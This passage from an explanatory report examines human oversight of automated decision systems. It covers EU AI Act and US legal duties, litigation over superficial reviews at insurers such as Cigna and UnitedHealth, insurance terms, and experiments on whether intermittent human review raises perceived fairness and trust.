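Reviewing a sample of decisions does not meet this test for the decisions outside the sample. If a large landlord's program rejects rental applications and a manager studies one in 20, the manager may meet all three conditions for that one, but the other 19 applicants keep their rights. As in Europe, human review on request can still help the business. CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* explains that the landlord need not offer an opt-out if applicants can appeal to a qualified reviewer who can overturn the decision.

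American medical regulation creates a similar incentive with a looser condition. Software that advises a health professional can avoid approval by the Food and Drug Administration if the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Crootof and colleagues point out that this exemption depends on what the developer intends the professional to do, and that nobody has to carry out the review. A team at Duke University worked with regulators to make sure that the exemption covered Sepsis Watch, its system for warning of a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital's blood-test program could not qualify, because it files results that no professional reads.

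### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and medicine.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The developer must build the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
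- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a serious risk, the deployer must suspend its use and report the problem. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

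Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act for mentioning the overseer's competence, training and authority only in its preamble. Article 26 of the final Act made these requirements binding. Their other criticism still applies, because the Act expects overseers to be aware of automation bias without explaining how to counter it.

Intermittent supervision can satisfy the Act, which does not require a person to approve each output. The exception is some uses of biometric identification, which generally need confirmation by two people. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the idea to a 2020 European Commission white paper that accepted several forms of oversight, including review after a decision had taken effect. An earlier expert group had suggested that intensive testing could make up for less supervision.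 But the Act also requires oversight to be effective and proportionate to the risk. A regulator could reasonably conclude that checking a random 5 per cent of blood results a day late met neither requirement.

No organisation has to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

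Complying with the AI Act will not by itself settle a damages claim. Suppose the hospital trains its nurse well, gives her the authority to stop the program and keeps every log. A regulator might find nothing wrong, but the injured patient can still argue that a careful hospital, knowing the danger, would have sent every high potassium level to a doctor. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence, but not proof, of reasonable care. A court can also find the program defective under the EU's product liability rules despite compliance with the Act.

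An organisation can also break the law without owing compensation. If the hospital had never trained the nurse, it would have breached Article 26, but training would not have helped her catch a result outside her sample. The EU's highest court ruled similarly in 2023 that people seeking compensation under the GDPR must show that a breach caused them damage. Uber's drivers may find that easier than most, because they can point to lost income. Sterling reports that a Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action for them.

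### Does a supervisor help in court?

Courts have sometimes accepted a decision partly because a person made it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The sentencing judge had also relied on other factors, and the court warned that a risk score must not determine the sentence.

Houston's school district relied heavily on a program to judge its teachers. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers pursue a claim that they could not fairly defend their jobs because they had no way to check the program's scores. Crootof and colleagues argue that American agencies have a strong incentive to involve a person because doing so makes such challenges harder.

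A human supervisor can also reduce what a company owes by bearing part of the fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver's share of the fault spared Tesla about $86 million in compensatory damages. This benefit depends on who is liable for the supervisor's mistakes. The driver was Tesla's customer, but a nurse who supervises a hospital's system is an employee, so the hospital still pays if a court blames the nurse. Developers therefore have more to gain from a human supervisor than deployers do.

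None of these cases isolates the effect of oversight. Houston's teachers and the Wisconsin defendant challenged different kinds of decisions, and nobody knows what the Florida jury would have awarded if the car had been driverless. A fair test would compare similar claims against similar organisations, some with a human supervisor and some without. This is difficult because the evidence and the amount paid in settlements usually remain private.

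### Insurance and contract terms

Insurers have a financial reason to find out whether supervision reduces the number or size of claims. If it does, owners of supervised systems should pay lower premiums.

Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, who work for the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, doubt that supervision is a general remedy. Writing in their own names for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they warned that requiring a person to check an AI system can create a false sense of security or even increase the risk. They based this on reasoning about bias and human error, not on claims data.

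Some insurance depends more on the AI system than on the person supervising it. Munich Re sells policies that pay out when an AI model performs worse than promised, so it has to assess the model. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. They apply when the AI contributed to the harm and contain no exception for output that a person had reviewed.

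Removing the person can create a need for more insurance. Crootof and colleagues give the example of IDx-DR, a program that makes a diagnosis without a doctor and is covered by malpractice insurance for that reason. The coverage shows who expects to be sued, but not whether a doctor's involvement would have prevented any claims.

Measuring how human review affects claims would take a lot of data. Suppose that meaningful review cuts the share of companies with a claim each year from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting this within a year, an insurer would need about 2,300 companies with review and 2,300 without. Even then, review might not explain the whole difference, because companies that pay for careful reviewers may also buy better software. The policies described above do not show how much having a supervisor changes the price of insurance.

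A contract can also require an organisation to supervise its system. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required a qualified professional to review certain high-stakes advice and decisions, including some about health, insurance and employment, before they took effect. A customer that reviewed only 5 per cent of them would have breached the policy for the other 95 per cent. If a patient or job applicant then sued, the customer might also have to answer to Anthropic for the breach.

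### When oversight makes a case worse

When a supervisor notices a problem, the organisation gains knowledge of it. If a hospital ignores a nurse's report of a problem, a patient who is injured later has much stronger evidence of negligence. Ignoring repeated warnings could justify punitive damages in some American states. Supervisors face a similar risk, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had overruled a correct alert.

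Logs can show that a review was too quick to be a real assessment. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process was a simple way to speed up payments and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. If Cigna had openly automated the rejections, the patients could not have pointed to doctors signing them after about a second of review, although they might have had other grounds to sue.

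A company can also promise a review that does not take place. Patients and their families accused UnitedHealth, another American insurer, of using a program to stop paying too early for care after hospital stays. The company denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. The insurer had stated in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the patients could argue that it had broken a promise.

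These risks are a poor reason to stop supervising or to keep fewer records. A hospital that never checked its program could be negligent for that alone, and destroying evidence can bring separate penalties. An organisation is safer if it promises only the review that its staff can carry out and acts on what they find.

### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green sees the legal advantages of oversight as part of the problem. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight in his 2022 paper on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. He argues that all three kinds depend on oversight that people mostly cannot provide.

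Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm. An agency that doubts whether an algorithm is accurate or fair enough to use can adopt it anyway and add a reviewer. The reviewer's presence reassures the public, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, and nobody has to decide whether the algorithm should be used at all. Green would require the agency to decide that first, and would give the public a chance to review and reject its justification.

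Green's criticism fits Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, although Cigna is a private company. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes a similar criticism of American states that are now adding human review to their rules for government AI. He calls review that is too thin to work "procedural theater". Goldenfein goes further in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, treating oversight rules as a management tool that helps organisations distribute accountability and liability, which could make even an ineffective reviewer useful to them.

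Green's proposal would be demanding. Evidence about oversight often comes from experiments that differ from the job in question, so an agency might have to run its own trial before it could justify using the system. But a trial can be as simple as planting known errors among the loan officer's files.

### Giving the person a defined job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price blame lawmakers for much of this. They call the habit of adding a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have drawn up since 1951. The combination can have the weaknesses of both, as when an official too rushed to use their judgement approves a biased score.

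"Humans in the Loop" proposes that lawmakers specify the role a person is meant to serve in an automated system, and it identifies nine types of role. The most familiar is correcting errors. A person may also keep things running when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or be someone who can be held accountable. The remaining roles include slowing the process down, helping people use the system, and preserving a human job.

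A law that only requires "human review" allows a lender to use its officer in any of these three roles, though they need different people and working conditions. If the officer is there to correct errors, they need information that the program lacks and enough time to use it. If the aim is to treat applicants with respect, the officer has to talk to them, which may not make the decisions any more accurate. If the officer is there to take the blame, the lender has an incentive to provide neither time nor information.

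Colorado's law on facial recognition by government agencies is more specific. When agencies use the technology in decisions with legal effects, trained people with the authority to change those decisions must review them. Crootof and colleagues still consider the training requirement vague. They recommend that lawmakers regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together, as regulators of railways and nuclear plants already do.

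### What an imperfect check still offers

A human reviewer can be worth having without catching most errors, which is the best reply to Green. Staff at the child-abuse hotline noticed some of the program's wrong scores because they had also heard from the caller. Someone who has lost a job or a loan can explain a mistake to a reviewer and may learn some of the reasons for the decision. The Uber driver who was interviewed before losing access at least had a chance to respond.

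The strongest evidence for this reply comes from appeals. KFF, an American health research organisation, studied private Medicare plans, which mainly insure people over 65. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the plans reversed about 82 per cent of those they reconsidered. The figures show that a second review can change many decisions, but they do not measure how well people correct machines, because people as well as programs made the original decisions.

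These figures also show that reviewing refusals only on request leaves most of them unchecked. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 were appealed, 96 of them successfully, and the other 883 went unchallenged. Many of those may have been correct, but some of the patients were probably too ill to appeal or did not know that they could. An organisation that looked only at appeals would miss any errors in those patients' cases, so it would also need to check a sample of uncontested refusals.

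## Does human oversight build public trust?

Organisations also add human reviewers to reassure the people their systems affect. Researchers who study whether this works measure at least four things. Trust is a willingness to rely on a system or on the organisation that runs it. Perceived fairness is a judgement about how the organisation reaches its decisions. Acceptance is agreement that the organisation may use the system at all. Actual use is whether people use the system when they have a choice.

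Thinking a system is fair, believing it is accurate, and using it do not always go together. A patient may think it fair that the hospital's program treats every blood sample alike, doubt the program's accuracy, and use it anyway because the town has only one hospital. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, which found that researchers had studied trust inconsistently. A finding that people consider a system fair is therefore weak evidence about whether they will use it.

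### A person who checks only some of the time

In the closest test of intermittent supervision, *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about three public decisions: where to send police, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures for making all three decisions and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

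| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm and an official both analyse every case, and the official decides | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| The official usually relies on the algorithm alone and analyses only some cases | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Having an official analyse every case raised the fairness rating by 0.56 points over the algorithm alone. Having the official analyse only some cases raised it by 0.20 points, about a third as much. The 0.20-point increase is small. A person reading about light supervision would give a higher rating than a person reading about the algorithm alone only about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. This estimate assumes that ratings typically vary by about 1.55 points, the figure Hermstrüwer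 and Langenbach used when they checked how small an effect they could detect.

Participants rated light supervision about as highly as an official working without an algorithm, so people seem willing to let officials delegate a lot. But the official in this experiment always had the final say. The hospital's nurse reviews results a day after the program has filed them, and participants might have rated that arrangement lower. The sample was also unusual, since 63 per cent were men and most had a degree. On average, participants rated even the algorithm alone above the midpoint of the scale.

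Expected accuracy explains much of the preference for having both the official and the algorithm look at every case, but not the low score for the algorithm alone. Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as an official alone but less fair.

A smaller experiment found no benefit from light supervision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about a bank that had rejected a loan application. For some participants, the process was fully automated, while for others, a bank employee reviewed the decision if the program's confidence was low. The two groups rated the procedure's fairness almost identically, and the data were about seven times as likely if the review had no effect as if it had one. An earlier study in which a person supervised every decision also found no effect.

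The two experiments' results are compatible. Yurrita's team chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found. Light supervision probably makes a procedure seem only slightly fairer, if at all.

### Accuracy, cost and appeals

People may care about oversight but care more about other things. *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom. Participants repeatedly chose between two systems for processing visas or parking permits. The systems differed at random in features such as how much of the decision the algorithm made, how accurate it was and whether applicants could appeal.

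For visa decisions, raising the human share from zero to 75 per cent made people 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent added 18 points. Removing the right to appeal reduced the likelihood by 9 points, and raising the cost of each application from £10 to £1,000 reduced it by 20.

These comparisons depend partly on the ranges the researchers chose. An increase from £10 to £1,000 would put off almost anyone, and raising an algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent cuts its errors from 200 to 10 per 1,000 decisions. But even a smaller improvement in accuracy, from 80 to 90 per cent, added 8 points, twice as much as human involvement did.

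More human involvement was not always more popular. In one version of the parking task, officials had a lot of discretion to judge applicants' needs and caring responsibilities. A 25 per cent human share was the most popular in that version, but the evidence for even that preference was weak. Larger shares brought no reliable gain. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, a press release about the study, suggests that people worry about biased officials as well as biased machines.

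Horvath and colleagues expected a larger human role to make up for a system's other faults, but found little evidence that it did. Participants disliked inaccurate systems and systems without appeals about as much when people were heavily involved as when they were less involved. Adding a human reviewer to an unreliable government program is therefore unlikely to win public support.

Horvath's survey took place in December 2019, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two waves of a survey, reports that acceptance has since fallen. People today might give more weight to human involvement than Horvath's participants did, or they might be more wary of every system.

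Other experiments have found a clearer preference for people. Naomi Aoki ran an online experiment on public trust in AI, and the title of the 2021 study stresses "the importance of the assurance that 'humans are still in the decision loop'". For *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), Orbán and Stefkovics asked 2,100 people in Hungary about decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Participants trusted decisions with human involvement more than automated ones in every domain except investment. The Hungarian experiment compared human decisions with automated ones, so it does not show how much trust an occasional reviewer would add.

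The exception for investment fits a pattern in earlier research. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a study in which people judged algorithms and humans about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. People may see investment as mostly calculation. If so, a human reviewer would reassure a job applicant more than an investor, even if the reviewer caught more errors for the investor.

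### Does the person need any power?

People may like human involvement for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. According to In-Mind, they may expect a person to show empathy, consider their circumstances, explain the decision or be open to persuasion, and they may want someone to hold accountable. A person can also make an unfamiliar process feel more familiar, much as a picture of a bank card does when someone pays by phone. A reviewer with no authority could provide that familiarity but could not change a decision in response to a good argument.

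The reviewer's power seems to matter. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) described scenarios in which a city uses AI to find illegal holiday rentals. Half of the scenarios were fully automated. In the others, the AI only flagged suspicious properties, and an official evaluated each one and made the final decision.

The 223 participants thought the arrangement with an official was more capable and more benevolent. The difference between the two arrangements accounted for about 32 per cent of the variation in perceived ability and 18 per cent of the variation in perceived benevolence. Participants also rated the process with an official about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, compared with a gain of 0.20 points from light supervision in the American experiment. Even with an official, the city's average benevolence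 score was still slightly negative on a scale from −3 to 3.

Unlike the loan experiment, this one found an effect. The researchers suggest this is because their official made the decisions instead of monitoring the AI. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in subject and in what they measured. A better test would keep the holiday rental scenario the same and change only the official's role.

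Formal authority may not be enough either. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the official had the final say under both mixed procedures, but participants rated the one in which the official analysed every case 0.36 points higher. They seem to have wanted the official to use that authority in each case.

### Appeals and explanations

The loan experiment also tested a right to contest the decision, which had a much larger effect than the reviewer did. The right accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in perceived procedural fairness after the researchers controlled for the other features of the process.

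The study tested two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and add information, and the original system would reconsider the application. In the other, a person not previously involved would make a new decision using the original information. Participants rated both well above having no appeal, with no reliable difference between the two. People therefore seem to value the chance to correct a mistake even when an automated system handles the appeal, although a secondary analysis suggested that they considered review by a new person more ethical.

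Participants felt that Kim had little say even when Kim could appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one. The bank had still turned Kim down, and the appeal would come only after the decision.

A good explanation can reduce the need for a human decision-maker. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on a refugee's request to move, a nursery place and a university application. Either a person or a machine made the decision. Some versions gave no reasons, one stated only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", and the most detailed explained how the rules applied to that applicant.

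Participants generally considered human decisions fairer than automated ones. Giving specific reasons, rather than abstract rules or no reasons, made both seem fairer, but it helped automated decisions more and sometimes closed the gap. An agency that cannot afford to have officials reread every refusal might therefore do more for perceived fairness by explaining each one properly. Explanations can also help applicants spot mistakes that give them grounds for appeal. But a wrong decision can come with a convincing explanation, so higher fairness ratings do not prove that decisions have improved.

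### What people know about the overseer

People can judge oversight sensibly only if they know what it involves. Participants in these experiments never learned how many errors the overseer misses. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants read that the official would analyse "some cases", which could mean one in two or one in 200. Horvath's participants learned how accurate the algorithm was but not how accurate the administrator was.

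A better experiment could use three notices about the hospital's blood tests. The first would state that a nurse oversees the program. The second would add that the nurse checks 200 of the 4,000 results each day. The third would add that the nurse detects 70 per cent of the errors in those 200, so about 96 per cent of all errors go undetected. If trust fell sharply from the first notice to the third, the first had been reassuring people by omitting this information. People can use such information, since some mock jurors judged a radiologist less harshly once they knew an AI program's error rate.

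The nearest evidence concerns the weaknesses of AI in government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Describing AI as doing the work with clear benefits, rather than human officials doing it, raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense of losing control from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

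Some participants also read that AI decisions can be hard to challenge. Their sense of losing control averaged 5.36, and their trust in government fell below the level for human officials. The results were similar for participants who read that AI was hard to scrutinise or that the government could become dependent on it. About two-thirds or more of each group wanted the state to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues call this risk "failure by success". A government introduces AI, services improve and trust rises, but trust later falls as people learn how little they can do about a wrong decision. The researchers did not tell participants about a weak human reviewer, so the experiment cannot show that learning about one would have the same effect. It does suggest that trust based on good service can disappear when people learn that they cannot get a mistake corrected.

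Many people already doubt that governments will keep a human in charge. In a 2025 OECD survey, 37 per cent of respondents were confident that government agencies would maintain human oversight and final authority in critical areas, while 36 per cent were not, according to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). The rest were neutral or did not know. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI.

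Those attitudes may affect how people react to a particular reviewer. Before the holiday-rental experiment, Yurrita's team interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Six judged the proposed system partly by their past dealings with public authorities, and four partly by whether they agreed with the rental rules. A reviewer who works for the city is unlikely to reassure someone who distrusts the city.

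### Robotaxis, prescriptions and actual use

What people do may differ from what they tell researchers, but riding in a robotaxi isn't evidence that a passenger trusts the remote staff who assist it. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week when Senator Markey began investigating its remote staff in February 2026, which is evidence that many people were willing to use the cars. Some of them may not have known that remote assistants existed, and others may have cared more about the price or the wait.

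A later change in ridership would not answer the question either. Suppose news of the investigation led one passenger in 20 to stop riding, and Waymo lost 20,000 rides a week as a result but gained 40,000 by expanding into new areas. Ridership would still rise by 5 per cent. Opinion polls would also be hard to interpret. The Santa Monica collision and the Austin school bus incident both happened in January, so a fall in trust in February could have had several causes.

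To test whether information about remote assistance affects use, a company could show a short description of it to a random half of its new customers before their first booking, then compare how many in each half took a ride. The experiment would include only people who had already downloaded the app.

The number of requests in Utah's prescription scheme is just as hard to interpret. Some patients may have used the service because a doctor was involved, and others because they wanted a cheap renewal without an appointment. If requests hold steady once doctors review only a sample, patients may not mind the change or may not have noticed it.

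A safeguard can also look less valuable than it is because people rarely use it. A right to appeal was popular in the experiments, but few refusals by private Medicare plans led to an appeal. Many people may value the option without expecting to need it, as they do with insurance.

### When reassurance is misplaced

The main ethical objection to weak oversight is that it can persuade people to trust a system that is no safer than before. In-Mind's example is a hospital where doctors approve an AI program's diagnoses. Patients may assume the doctors make the diagnoses more accurate, can explain them and can change them. If none of that is true, the patients' trust is unwarranted, and the hospital may use the program more widely because patients are comfortable with it.

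Unwarranted trust does the most damage when it stops people from protecting themselves. Suppose the blood-test program makes 1,000 dangerous errors over 100 days, and patients catch 200 of them (20 per cent) by asking their own doctors to look at the results. The hospital then advertises that a nurse oversees the program. The nurse checks a 5 per cent sample, which contains 50 of the errors, and recognises 35 of those (70 per cent). If reassured patients now query only half as many results, they catch about 97 of the remaining 965. Together, the nurse and the patients catch about 132 errors, 68 fewer than the patients caught on their own before the hospital advertised the oversight.

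The figures are hypothetical, and light supervision made so little difference in the experiments that it might not change patients' behaviour this much. But the participants read a fairly honest description of the supervision, whereas a hospital that advertises "human oversight" lets patients imagine that someone reads every result. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment gave a fairness rating of 4.84 to a procedure like the hospital's and 5.20 to one like the procedure patients imagine.

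Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has value even if it prevents few errors. A person who loses a job or a benefit may be entitled to an explanation from someone who can be held responsible, and to a chance to contest the decision. On this view, respect for people is itself a reason for oversight, and the trust that follows is a side benefit. The loan experiment gives this view some support, because participants saw a process with an appeal as fairer even though they had no evidence that the appeal would succeed.

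This is a good argument for a named official who hears appeals and can reverse decisions, but a poor one for the nurse, who never speaks to patients and usually checks someone else's result. It also doesn't excuse an appeal process in which reviewers uphold every refusal without reading the file, because that misleads applicants about the process as well as refusing them.

The hospital could avoid much of the ethical problem by telling patients that a nurse checks about one result in 20 and that anyone can ask for theirs to be reread. Some patients would probably trust the program less after reading that. If 1 per cent of each day's patients asked, the nurse would need another 80 minutes to read the 40 extra results, at two minutes each. Patients who didn't ask would know that the nurse had probably not checked their results.
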